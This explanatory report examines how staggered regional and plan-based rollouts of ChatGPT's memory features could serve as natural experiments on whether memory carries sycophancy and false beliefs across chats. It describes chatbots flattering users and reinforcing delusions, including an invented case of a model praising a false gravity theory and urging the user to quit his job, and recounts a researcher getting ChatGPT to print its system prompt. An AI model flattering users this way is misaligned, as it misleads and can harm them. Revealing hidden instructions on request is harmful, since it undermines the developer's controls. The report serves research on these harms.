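# Staggered Rollouts of Chatbot Memory Features as Natural Experiments

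## What is a staggered rollout, and what could it show about chatbot memory?

A staggered rollout releases a feature to different groups of users on different dates. OpenAI released a memory feature for its chatbot, ChatGPT, this way in April 2025. Plus and Pro subscribers in most countries got the feature, which let ChatGPT draw on their past conversations, while those in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland had to wait, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025). For about four weeks, the subscribers still waiting used the same chatbot without the new feature, so they form a comparison group for those who had it.

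The comparison is worth making because chatbots sometimes flatter their users or support false beliefs. Users can escape this behaviour by opening a new chat if it ends with the conversation, but that may not help if memory carries it over.

### How ChatGPT's memory works

The language model inside ChatGPT does not by itself retain anything between conversations. It produces each reply from the text it is given, called its context. The context begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions and information that OpenAI places before the user's first message. Memory adds text about the user's past to this context.

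Saved memories, introduced in 2024, are a list of short facts, such as that the user lives in Seattle. Users can read the list and delete entries. ChatGPT adds most entries unprompted, although OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes them as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 saved memories and found an explicit request behind only 4% of them, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) put the share at 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. The 4% figure comes from a search for trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so it misses requests phrased in other ways, though probably too few to make requested entries the majority. A false belief can therefore end up on the list without anyone asking ChatGPT to remember it.

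Chat-history reference, the feature of April 2025, goes beyond the list. OpenAI describes it vaguely, saying that relevant information from past conversations may go into new ones when the setting is on. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tried to find out what that information was by getting ChatGPT to print its system prompt on two accounts. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, reports that the output for his main account included 15 notes on how he likes his answers, 8 summaries of topics going back to 2023, 14 facts about him, some data on his device and habits, and a record of roughly his 40 latest chats. The record gave each chat's time, a brief label and every message he had typed, but not ChatGPT's replies. A model can make things up when asked to recite its prompt, and Rehberger warns that some details may be wrong.

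The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes a harmless example of this text affecting a response. He uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to add a pelican costume. It added the costume and a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a place he had not mentioned in that chat. ChatGPT explained that he had mentioned being there before. A chatbot's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the profile Willison later extracted listed Half Moon Bay as his home.

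OpenAI calls the process that produces such profiles "dreaming". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it runs in the background and writes a memory state from many conversations, without waiting for the user to say "remember this". The first version arrived with chat-history reference and supplemented the saved list. Version 3, from June 2026, is the basis of a new memory system and also revises entries as time passes, so that a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. ChatGPT's "memory" was therefore a different feature in summer 2026 than in spring 2025, and an effect found for one may not hold for the other.

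Users who have both saved memories and chat-history reference get a separate switch for each, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, but turning off saved memories also turns off chat-history reference. Turning memory off leaves old chats in place. If the user later turns it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats, including ones that took place without memory.

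Users can also avoid memory through the other option, Temporary Chat. The April 2025 update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) described it as a mode that neither used memory nor added to it. Temporary chats still add nothing to memory, but users can now decide at the start whether they read existing memories. A researcher who treats every temporary chat as free of memory, as was correct in 2025, would now misclassify some of them.

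### How a false belief could pass from one chat to the next

Sustained undesired behaviour is behaviour that the developer does not want and that recurs across separate conversations with the same user. The main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots in the logs studied ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Three hundred such messages in one long chat would be undesired behaviour, but they would count as sustained only if the flattery recurred when the user started a new chat.

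Memory could bring this about as follows. The case is invented.

1. On Monday a man tells ChatGPT that he has worked out a new theory of gravity and asks whether it holds up. It does not.
2. The model calls the theory a breakthrough.
3. The exchange enters memory. His messages join the record of recent chats, and the background process writes a note: "User has developed a new theory of gravity."
4. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks whether to give up his job. He says nothing about physics, but the note is already in the context, and the model advises him that the job is holding back his research.
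5. He takes this for a second opinion. His next message is more confident, and it goes into memory too.

A lot depends on how step 3 is engineered. If Rehberger read the system prompt correctly, the 2025 version passed on what the user had typed but not the model's praise, so the praise could carry over only through the wording of a note. The note "User has developed a new theory" would preserve the praise, while "User believes he has developed a new theory" would give the model a reason to be careful in the next chat.

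*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposed a feedback loop, not specific to memory, in which a user's beliefs and a chatbot's behaviour reinforce each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) then split the loop into four pathways: the chatbot's messages can influence its own later messages or the user's, and the user's messages can influence the user's own later messages or the chatbot's. This split helps show what memory might add. Without memory, the chatbot's influence on itself ought to stop when a chat closes, because the next context contains nothing from the old conversation. The user still carries his beliefs into the next chat, so his influence on himself continues.

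The loop through memory is a hypothesis, and there is a simple alternative explanation. The man could begin Thursday's chat by explaining his theory again, and a sycophantic model with no memory would again call it a breakthrough. The two cases would look much the same to an observer, who would see the chatbot agree on both Monday and Thursday. The simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggest that this alternative should be taken seriously. The simulated users update their beliefs rationally, and some know that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Those informed users fall into false certainty less often than naive ones, but some still do. The spiral works through the user's own beliefs, which the user brings to each new chat.

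Studies of real chat logs have not settled the question either. Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people and found that a statistical model with influence in both directions fitted much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed the same way without them. But the finding relies on the order of the messages, and the researchers accept that an unmeasured factor could produce the same pattern. Their model also has no term for memory, so it cannot distinguish a belief that returned through ChatGPT's notes from one that the user brought up again.

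### Why users with memory off are a poor comparison

The obvious test is to compare people who have memory on with people who have it off. Memory is the treatment, meaning the thing whose effect is in question. To know how it affected the man with the theory, we would need to know the counterfactual, which is how his conversations would have gone in the same weeks without it. Nobody can observe that, so a comparison group of other people has to stand in for it, and the result is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are alike.

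People who choose their own settings probably differ from one another. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions linked well-judged use of memory to immersion and a sense of shared experience. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of chatbots that people had set up for support, six participants wanted a comprehensive record of their conversations for continuity and depth, while several others wanted to remove conversations. People also differ in how aware they are of memory features. Only 12 of the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat, and one participant said they would turn memory off for some tasks now that they had learned what it did.

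These samples are small, and none of them shows how memory settings relate to sycophancy. They do make it plausible that people who rely on a chatbot emotionally are more likely to want memory, and such people may also draw more flattery from the chatbot whatever the setting. Emotional reliance would then be a confounder, something that affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome.

A hypothetical example shows how much a confounder can distort a comparison. Suppose half of 1,000 users are emotionally engaged with the chatbot. Sycophancy recurs for 30% of the engaged users and 10% of the others, and memory has no effect on it. If 80% of the engaged users and 40% of the others keep memory on, sycophancy recurs for 140 of the 600 users with memory on (23%) and 60 of the 400 with it off (15%). A study comparing the two groups would find a gap of about eight percentage points, caused entirely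 by which users chose to keep memory on.

In principle, a researcher can correct for emotional reliance by comparing users with similar levels of it, but only after measuring it, and other confounders would remain. Heavy users give the system more to remember. On a second account that Rehberger had barely used until a few weeks earlier, the section for facts about the user contained only the words "Nothing yet." Some people may turn memory off because it flattered them, in which case the outcome affects the treatment. A user's setting also doesn't always reflect whether they like the feature. Willison intensely disliked the new feature but left it on because he wanted to see ChatGPT as ordinary users see it.

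### Randomized tests and natural experiments

A randomized test assigns memory by chance instead of letting users choose it. With enough users, emotionally engaged people will be about equally common in the groups with and without memory, as will people with traits that no one thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups beyond what luck would produce is then the effect of memory.

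*Tailored to you* (2026) shows why a study of chatbot memory needs a control group. The study followed participants over several sessions and compared a memory condition and a survey condition with a control. Ratings of the chatbot's competence rose from session to session, but they rose just as much in the control group. Without that group, the rise might have looked like a benefit of memory. The study also found no detectable difference between memory and control in how appropriate people found the replies or how much they regretted what they had shared. These measures are users' opinions, however, and people may be content with a chatbot that flatters them.

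OpenAI is best placed to run such a test on ChatGPT, because it could withhold memory from a random share of accounts. It came close in February 2024, when it gave saved memories to a small portion of users "to learn how useful it is", but it did not explain in the announcement how it chose them. Outside researchers can recruit volunteers, but severe cases are hard to study this way. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to run an experiment designed to evoke long delusional episodes. Randomly delaying access to memory would be much easier to defend, but if serious harm is rare, detecting a change in it would require a very large number of users.

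In a natural experiment, something other than the researcher or the user's own choice decides who gets the treatment and when. In April 2025, a Plus or Pro subscriber's access to chat-history reference depended mostly on their country. A lonely subscriber in Lyon who wanted the feature could not have it, while one in Montreal who already had memory on got it without asking. Rehberger guessed that European data protection law caused the delay, since users had no proper way to inspect their profiles. If that guess is right, the rollout would meet a key requirement of a natural experiment, because the legal reason for the delay would have little to do with how sycophantic ChatGPT was towards Europeans.

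The group that waits also helps researchers separate the feature's effects from those of other events in the same weeks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record an update to the model GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and its withdrawal four days later over "overly agreeable responses". Anyone who studied only Canadian subscribers, before and after they got chat-history reference, would attribute some of that sycophancy to memory. If the update reached Europe on the same days, subscribers there show the update's effect without the new feature.

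Still, OpenAI did not choose at random which regions would get the feature first. Europeans differ from Canadians in language, habits and what they use a chatbot for, so researchers working with such data compare changes over time rather than raw levels. Users' own choices also affect the comparison again once the wait ends. When OpenAI brought chat-history reference to European subscribers in May, it left the feature off by default, so the Europeans who had it from then on were those who had turned it on in their settings.

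## Which users got memory features, and when?

OpenAI has released ChatGPT's memory in stages since February 2024, and at nearly every stage some users got the new feature before others. When Plus subscribers got saved memories in April 2024, the launch excluded Europe and Korea, where subscribers had no ChatGPT memory at all. When chat-history reference launched a year later, Europeans had already had saved memories for about seven months and lacked only the newer feature. The 2024 gap can therefore help estimate the effect of first access to memory, while the later gaps can only help estimate the effect of an upgrade.

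Most launches went to paying users first, so when users got access depended partly on their subscription plan. Plus costs $20 a month, and Pro cost $200 until OpenAI added a cheaper version in April 2026. Go, a low-cost plan, launched in India in August 2025. Team (later renamed Business), Enterprise and Edu are plans for companies, schools and universities.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's release notes. Two of the most important, September 2024 and 10 April 2025, have no memory entry there. OpenAI recorded them as updates to its February 2024 announcement, where they are easy to miss. Willison (2025) wrote that, as far as he could tell, the closest thing to an official announcement of the April 2025 launch was a tweet.

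| Date | What changed | Who got it | Default | Comparison it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | Test of saved memories (first access) | A small portion of Free and Plus users | Apparently on | Date within a plan: testers and everyone else |
| 29 April 2024 | Saved memories (first access) | Plus, outside Europe and Korea | Apparently on | Region; also Plus and Free |
| By 5 September 2024 | Saved memories (first access) | Plus in Europe and Korea; Free, Team and Enterprise | Not stated | None: it ends the comparisons begun in April |
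| 10 April 2025 | Chat-history reference (upgrade) | Pro, then Plus, outside the European group | On if memory was on | Region; paid plans and Free; date within Plus and Pro |
| 8–9 May 2025 | Chat-history reference (upgrade) | Plus and Pro in the European group | Off | Region, but now in the default only |
| 3 June 2025 | Lighter chat-history reference (upgrade) | Free | On if memory was on; off in the European group | Region, in the default only |
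| From 18 August 2025 | "Longer memory" with the Go plan (upgrade) | Go subscribers, country by country | Part of the subscription | Region, mixed with Go's other benefits |
| 15 October 2025 | Automatic management of saved memories (upgrade) | Plus and Pro worldwide, first on the web | Apparently on | Plan |
| 15 January 2026 | Better retrieval of details from past chats (upgrade) | Plus and Pro worldwide | On with chat-history reference | Plan |
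| 5 May 2026 | Better use of past chats, saved memories, files and Gmail (upgrade) | Plus and Pro | Not stated | Plan |
| 4 June 2026 | Dreaming version 3 (upgrade) | Plus and Pro in the United States | On, with a way back to the old system | Region and plan |

### First access to memory in 2024

OpenAI began testing saved memories in ChatGPT with some Free and Plus users in February 2024, about eleven weeks before other Plus subscribers got the feature. During those weeks, some people had the feature while others on the same plan, often in the same country, did not. Only OpenAI knows how it chose the testers and which accounts took part, so comparing the two groups is of little use to anyone outside the company.

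The regional gap that followed is easier to use. Plus subscribers got saved memories on 29 April, except in Europe and Korea. TestingCatalog, a site that reports on new features in AI products, said the rollout in the EU and Korea took about two weeks and was complete by early September. Subscribers there had waited 16 to 18 weeks, about four times as long as Europeans waited for chat-history reference in 2025. During a longer gap, a false belief has more chances to recur in a new chat.

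It is less clear which countries waited. OpenAI's launch note is missing a word and reads "except in Europe Korea". McKay, in *ChatGPT's Memory Feature Rolls Out to Most Users*, wrote that Europe and Korea were excluded but didn't list countries, and TestingCatalog mentioned only EU users when the wait ended. Subscribers in Britain, Switzerland or Norway may or may not have had to wait. Researchers with access to accounts could settle this by looking up the earliest saved memories in each of those countries. Without that access, they should probably leave those countries out.

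The date for Free users is also uncertain. On 5 September 2024 OpenAI wrote that memory "is now available" to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users, so Free users had it by then but may have received it earlier. In the same update, OpenAI said that ChatGPT now tells users when it has saved something, a feature McKay had already described in April. OpenAI may therefore have been summarizing several months of changes, and the comparison between Plus and Free users could have ended well before September.

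Subscribers in the waiting countries could still carry information from chat to chat through custom instructions, where users write what they want ChatGPT to know about them in later conversations. A comparison based on the 2024 gap is therefore between users for whom ChatGPT saved information and users who had to write it down themselves.

Studying this gap would also reveal little about the stronger memory that came later. Looking back in 2026, OpenAI wrote that using saved memories could feel like talking to "someone who took a few notes" and forgot the rest. Even if saved memories had no effect on sycophancy, chat-history reference could still have one.

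Korea makes the 2024 gap more useful for research. Korean subscribers waited along with Europeans in 2024, but got chat-history reference with most of the world in April 2025. Suppose a study finds in both years that sycophancy recurs less often among Europeans while they wait. Memory may be the reason, or European chats may have been developing differently anyway. If memory is the reason, Koreans should follow the European pattern in 2024 and the American one in 2025, though the size of the effect may differ between years because the two features differ.

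### The European wait of 2025

OpenAI announced chat-history reference on 10 April 2025. Users in 32 European countries had to wait: the 27 members of the European Union, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. OpenAI's release notes describe the European Economic Area as "EU + UK" and list Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein separately. The area actually includes those three and excludes the United Kingdom, but the combined list comes to the same 32 countries.

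OpenAI does not explain in the announcements how it decides which country an account belongs to. It could go by the billing address, the app store or where the user connects from. A French student in Montreal might count as French under one rule and Canadian under another. Such users are probably few, but a researcher who uses the wrong rule will put some of them in the wrong group.

Not all subscribers outside Europe got the feature on 10 April. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that it was rolling out to Pro users that day and would reach Plus users "soon". In *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted a help page on which OpenAI said it was "slowly rolling out access". OpenAI has not published the order in which accounts got access or the date the rollout finished.

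A study that treats every account outside Europe as having chat-history reference from 10 April would underestimate the feature's harm if some accounts got it later. Suppose the feature raises the share of users for whom sycophancy recurs by four percentage points from the day an account gets it. If these accounts had it for an average of only three of the four weeks, the study would find an effect of three points.

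OpenAI's records would show when each user got the new memory, and users may have records too. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT*, a splash screen notified each user once their account had the feature. A volunteer who took a screenshot could supply an exact date. Most people will not have kept one, and those who did are likely to be unusually interested in the feature.

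The date Europe's rollout finished is better documented than the date it began. On 8 May OpenAI wrote that the feature was rolling out to all Plus and Pro users, including those in the EU. The news site LatestLY reproduced a 9 May post in which OpenAI announced that the rollout in the European group was complete. The wait therefore ended 28 or 29 days after the 10 April announcement. Some Europeans may have got the feature a little before 8 May, since OpenAI gave no date for the first European accounts. A cautious researcher would leave out the first week of May, which would shorten an already short window by a quarter.

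Outside Europe, people who had opted out of memory did not get the upgrade. A fair comparison should therefore include only accounts, in both regions, that had the saved memories feature turned on just before 10 April. The feature was available in Europe by then, so the same rule works for both groups.

From 9 May, eligible subscribers in both regions could use the feature, but the default setting differed. If many Europeans left the setting alone, the regions continued to differ in how many people used the feature long after the four weeks were over, which could give researchers months of further data. Researchers have to compare all eligible subscribers in each region, whatever their setting, so that users' own choices do not distort the comparison.

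### Why Europe waited

OpenAI attributed the delay to local rules that required external reviews. An angry subscriber in the forum thread wrote that OpenAI could not or would not meet the requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, on minimising data, obtaining consent and deleting information. This is a guess, like Rehberger's similar one, though it fits the official reason.

Other launches also suggest that the delay had little to do with how ChatGPT was behaving towards Europeans, because OpenAI often holds features back from the same countries. On 8 May 2025, it released a connection to the code-hosting site GitHub to Plus and Pro users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and added those places a week later. In August 2026, it held back Computer History, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's recent activity on a Mac, from the same places for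 a week. Neither feature has much to do with flattery. Because these delays are common, Europeans may be missing several new features at once, which a study of memory has to check.

European rules do not delay every change to memory. OpenAI released the updates of October 2025 and January 2026 to Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide, perhaps because the earlier reviews covered them or because the changes were too small to need new ones. A researcher therefore has to look up each launch rather than assume that Europe got the feature later.

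Europeans also could not prepare for the date, which makes the rollout a better natural experiment. If users know when a feature will arrive, some may change their habits beforehand, such as by putting off personal conversations until ChatGPT can remember them. When someone in *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* asked when Norway would get the feature, another user replied that OpenAI had given no timeline for the EU. He added that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and Operator, its agent for using websites, had taken about two months to arrive. A European going by those releases would have expected memory in June.

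The delay may have changed who stayed subscribed, though. The subscriber who complained about the GDPR also claimed that users were looking at rivals such as Claude and Gemini. If the Europeans who most wanted memory cancelled in April, those who remained would be less keen on it than subscribers elsewhere. One complaint doesn't show that many people left. Researchers with account data could count cancellations in each region and analyse people in the group they belonged to on 9 April, even if they later left.

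### Free users and the Go plan

Free users got a lighter form of chat-history reference on 3 June 2025, nearly eight weeks after the launch for paying users. OpenAI described it as "short term continuity across conversations", while the Plus and Pro version provided a longer-term understanding of the user. OpenAI did not specify how many days or chats either version covered. Comparing Free and paying users after June therefore means comparing users with less memory to users with more.

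Even before June, the comparison between plans was weaker than the one between regions. People choose whether to pay, and someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot probably uses it more than a free user does, and for different things. Subscribers also have access to other models and higher limits. These differences don't bias the comparison if they stay constant, because researchers compare changes over time, but OpenAI changes what each plan offers every few weeks.

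Free users in the European group had to opt in, and OpenAI showed them a prompt to do so. The note on the paid plans a month earlier mentions only that users must turn the feature on in their settings. If Plus and Pro subscribers saw no such prompt, they had to find the setting themselves. Take-up in Europe could then have been higher among Free users than among subscribers, the opposite of what one would expect from how much each group uses ChatGPT.

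Free users on phones also needed version 1.2025.147 or later of the app. Those who put off updating got the new memory later, probably without intending to. As a result, people on the same plan in the same country got it on different dates, for reasons that had little to do with their views on memory. These differences are still not random, because people who update late may be older or less active.

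OpenAI released the Go plan next, to countries in batches. It advertised the plan as everything in the Free plan plus, among other things, "longer memory for more personalized responses".

| Date in 2025 | Countries added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | India | 1 |
| 22 September | Indonesia | 2 |
| 8 October | 16 countries | 18 |
| 14 October | 71 countries | 89 |
| 28 October | Brazil | 90 |
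| 30 October | Austria, Czech Republic, Denmark, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden | 98 |

The Go rollout is a poor test of memory, even though its six dates in eleven weeks, covering nearly a hundred countries, are the richest set of launch dates in ChatGPT's history. Go subscribers got longer memory on the same day as more messages, larger file uploads, and more image generation and data analysis. If sycophancy recurred more often after a country got Go, the reason could be the memory or that people were sending more messages. The announcements also do not define "longer memory", so a researcher could not say how much more memory Go subscribers had.

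Most Free users presumably did not subscribe to Go, so any country-wide effect is hard to detect. India is a partial exception because, from 3 November 2025, OpenAI offered a free year of Go there to new customers, Free users and existing Go subscribers. The offer had ended by 21 January 2026. It would have attracted people who would never have paid for Go, so India's Go users should resemble its Free users more closely than Go users in other countries resemble theirs. However, the offer does not help separate the effect of memory from the effects of the plan's other features.

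### Updates that reached every region together

OpenAI released three updates to Plus and Pro subscribers between October 2025 and May 2026 and mentioned no regional delay. For these updates, researchers can only compare plans, which is a weak comparison for the reasons above. Each update also changed what "having memory" meant for subscribers, so a study that spans one of these dates needs to account for the change.

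The October update is the most relevant to false beliefs. Before then, the list of saved memories could fill up, and ChatGPT would show that memory was full. OpenAI then had ChatGPT manage the list itself, keeping some memories "top of mind" and moving others to the background, based partly on how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the topic. If a man brought up his theory of gravity every day, both factors would keep it near the top.

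Within the paid plans, a researcher could also compare how subscribers whose list was already full and those with only a dozen entries changed after 15 October. The update should have made the most difference to the first group and little to the second. Subscribers with full lists are heavier users, so the comparison depends on evidence that the two groups were changing in the same way before the update.

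In January 2026, ChatGPT became better at finding specific details from past chats when asked, and began showing the chats it used as sources. This mostly helps people who want to look something up. On 5 May 2026, it became better at drawing on past chats and saved memories without being asked, and for some users on files and Gmail too. This seems more likely to bring an old belief into an unrelated conversation, but OpenAI introduced a new default model the same day, so the effects of the memory change are hard to separate from those of the new model.

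Some conversations stay outside memory even for people who have it on. Since 22 August 2025, users have been able to create projects (folders of related chats) whose memory is kept separate from everything outside the project. Since 22 April 2026, ChatGPT has answered some common factual questions with "Fast answers", which do not use memory. Since 27 August 2026, users have been able to let temporary chats read memory. A researcher who labels every chat by the account's main memory setting will mislabel some of them, and the errors will differ before and after each date.

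Two other launches changed people's reasons for having memory on, without changing memory itself. On 22 December 2025 OpenAI released Your Year with ChatGPT, a summary of how each person had used the chatbot. Users could see it only if saved memories and chat-history reference were both on. It was available in the United Kingdom but in no other country of the European group. British users who had left chat-history reference off now had a reason to turn it on, but Irish users did not. If many did so, researchers could learn something about memory by comparing Britain and Ireland in early 2026. OpenAI has not published how many people changed the setting.

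The other launch, on 29 September 2025, let parents who link their account to a teenager's turn off memory for the teenager. The teenager does not choose, but selection is still a problem, because a parent who is worried about how attached a child has become to a chatbot is more likely to turn memory off.

### Dreaming version 3

OpenAI released version 3 of dreaming, its background process for writing memories, to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States on 4 June 2026. This time, subscribers in Canada, Australia and Japan had to wait as well as those in Europe. European rules cannot explain the delay in Canada, and OpenAI gave no reason for starting with the United States. Limited computing capacity is one possible explanation, since OpenAI wrote that it had built the new system partly to cope with hundreds of millions of users.

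Having Canada in the waiting group helps researchers. Canadians and Americans mostly share a language and use ChatGPT in similar settings, so their conversations are more likely to change in parallel than those of Americans and Poles. Free and Go users in the United States also had to wait, so they provide a second comparison. If the gap between American and Canadian subscribers changed by the same amount as the gap between American and Canadian Free users, the cause was probably something specific to the United States rather than the new memory.

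Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the wait ended, which weakens this launch as a natural experiment. OpenAI promised to expand to other countries and to Free and Go users "over the next few weeks", and on 12 June it wrote that the rollout was still under way. Its release notes up to 30 October 2026 give no date for version 3's arrival in Europe, or for Free users anywhere. The wait therefore lasted at least eight days for some users and may have lasted months for others.

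A researcher could find the dates by asking users. OpenAI said each user would receive a notice in ChatGPT when the update became available. It also said the update included a memory summary, a page that gives an overview of what ChatGPT remembers, so an account with this page probably has the new system. Volunteers in several countries who checked for the page each week would have produced a fairly good record of the rollout. Finding the dates afterwards is much harder, though a user may have an old screenshot of the notice.

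The upgrade may also have been large enough to have a visible effect. Plus and Pro users got twice the memory capacity along with the new process. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, the new system recalled facts about users and applied their preferences better than its predecessors. Users could switch back to the old saved memories in their settings, so some Americans counted as having version 3 would not have been using it.

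OpenAI calls its April 2025 process "Dreaming V0" and its June 2026 process "Dreaming V3". Versions 1 and 2 may never have left the company, or OpenAI may have released them without an announcement. If it did release them, chat-history reference changed on an unknown date in those fourteen months. A sudden shift in the data from that period could then be an effect of memory even though it matches no launch in the table.

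### Companies, schools and universities

Organisations got saved memories early, but it is unclear when they got chat-history reference. In September 2024, OpenAI listed Team and Enterprise, but not Edu, among the plans with memory. In April 2025 it promised chat-history reference to all three plans "in a few weeks". On 8 May it still described the feature as available only to Plus and Pro accounts, and Willison found the same wording on a help page on 21 May, nearly six weeks after the promise. Either the launch for organisations was late, or the wording referred only to personal accounts.

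OpenAI also left organisations out of its plan for version 3, which lists only Plus, Pro, Free and Go. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list dozens of changes between 9 September and 26 October 2026, but none to memory. In autumn 2026, an employee's work account may therefore have had an older version of memory than their personal account.

Even a published date would not establish when employees got a feature, because their administrators often decide. The model GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, reached Enterprise and Edu users only after an administrator enabled it. Similarly, the owner of an Enterprise account can turn memory off for the whole organisation. Employees without memory at work therefore did not choose to go without it, and their employer probably made the decision because of confidentiality rather than concern about flattery. If a company turned memory off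 on a known date, researchers could study its employees before and after the change, using similar companies as a comparison.

A study of companies is less useful because few employees will tell a company chatbot about their loneliness or their new theory of gravity. The most worrying cases of reinforced beliefs are likely to be on private accounts. Such a study could still measure milder sycophancy, such as a chatbot praising a poor business plan each time an employee asks about it.

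### Memory in Copilot and Gemini

Microsoft introduced memory in its chatbot Copilot at its 50th anniversary event, which Thurrott placed in the week before OpenAI's launch of 10 April 2025. Some people will therefore have got memory in both chatbots within days. Someone who uses both could express to ChatGPT a belief that Copilot had reinforced, and researchers with only ChatGPT's records would not know where it came from.

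In early September 2024, as ChatGPT's saved memories were reaching Europe and Korea, TestingCatalog reported that Google had released and then withdrawn a similar feature, Saved Info, for its chatbot Gemini. A withdrawal can be as informative as a launch, because if memory sustains a false belief, the belief should come up less often once the chatbot can no longer read its notes. If it comes up as often as before, the user is probably the one bringing it up. Saved Info seems to have been available too briefly for many beliefs to build up, so the withdrawal of a longer-lived feature would make a better test.

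## What is already known about memory and undesired behaviour?

Several research teams have tested memory by comparing a language model's replies to the same question with and without information about the user. In most of these tests, the information made the model more sycophantic. But nearly all of them score a single reply, and few use real people's chats, so they do not show whether a chatbot with memory flatters the same person week after week. Studies of real chat logs follow people for months, but they lack a comparison group.

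### Memory profiles made from real chats

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students at American colleges to use the study's chatbot in place of their usual chatbots for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on topics from recipes to statistics. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged that all ten posters behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

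Each model answered with no context, with a student's raw chats, and with a memory profile, which is a description of the student that a model had written from those chats.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with raw chats (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
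| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

For three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Llama's rise with raw chats is less reliable than the others, because 38% of the students' histories made the model write nonsense and the researchers left those out.

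Some of the rise in sycophancy had nothing to do with the user. Synthetic conversations on unrelated subjects raised it by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, about as much as the students' own chats did, and by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Apparently, any long context makes some models more agreeable. Memory lengthens the context, so a rollout study would count this increase as part of memory's effect, but deleting a false belief from the list of memories would not remove the increase.

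In a second test, the students rated how closely a model's explanations of government policy matched their politics. Giving the model their chats made no difference on average. The match improved only when the model had accurately inferred the student's views, which suggests that this kind of sycophancy depends on what can be inferred from the chats.

Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of ChatGPT or its rivals, because companies do not offer them through the interface that researchers use to query the models. The profiles they used instead may be cruder than the ones those features produce.

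### Tests with invented memories

For *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) invented memories instead of collecting chats. They gave 18 models lists of 4 to 16 facts about a user in the system prompt, much as ChatGPT does. In 200 of the test items, the list includes a belief or a claim to expertise, and the question calls for an objective answer. The median model failed 97.8% of these.

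That figure can't be used to estimate how often memory causes sycophancy in ordinary use, because an automated search looked for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and the researchers kept the most effective ones. They also counted an item as failed if at least one of three replies was bad. With the memories turned off, models failed much less often but were still sometimes sycophantic. The difference is evidence that memory makes sycophancy worse, but only on questions selected for that effect.

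The differences between models are more useful. GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used in spring 2025, failed 88% of the sycophancy items but only 13% of a set testing whether memories from one part of a user's life intrude on questions about another. Most other models did far worse on that second set, where the median failure rate was 53%. GPT-4o would therefore be more likely to endorse the hypothetical man's theory of gravity in a new chat about physics than to bring it up when he asks about his job.

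The way a product selects memories also affects sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only memories that closely resembled the question. With a strict threshold, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed 97% of the items in which a memory would have helped, up from 20%. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason not to set the threshold that high.

*OP-Bench* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tested 30 combinations of models and memory systems for sycophancy, irrelevance and repetition. Adding memory lowered their performance scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The conversations were again synthetic.

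### What a note leaves out

Memory systems often store short notes instead of whole conversations, and a note may keep a user's mistake but drop the correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated chats in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morals. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full chat or notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

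After the full chat, GPT-5.2 changed its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. With notes from the memory system Mem0, it did so on 41.2%. The figure was 34.3% with notes from MemOS and 18.1% with notes from Zep, two rival systems. On science and medicine questions, the rate stayed below 4% in every condition. Models may be more likely to keep their answers on factual questions than on moral ones.

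Mem0's notes record mainly what the user said, so the model later switched its answer almost as often when the assistant in the original chat had criticised the user's moral view (42.1% of questions) as when it had supported that view (43.7%). Zep keeps more of the assistant's side, and with Zep, criticism lowered the switching rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%.

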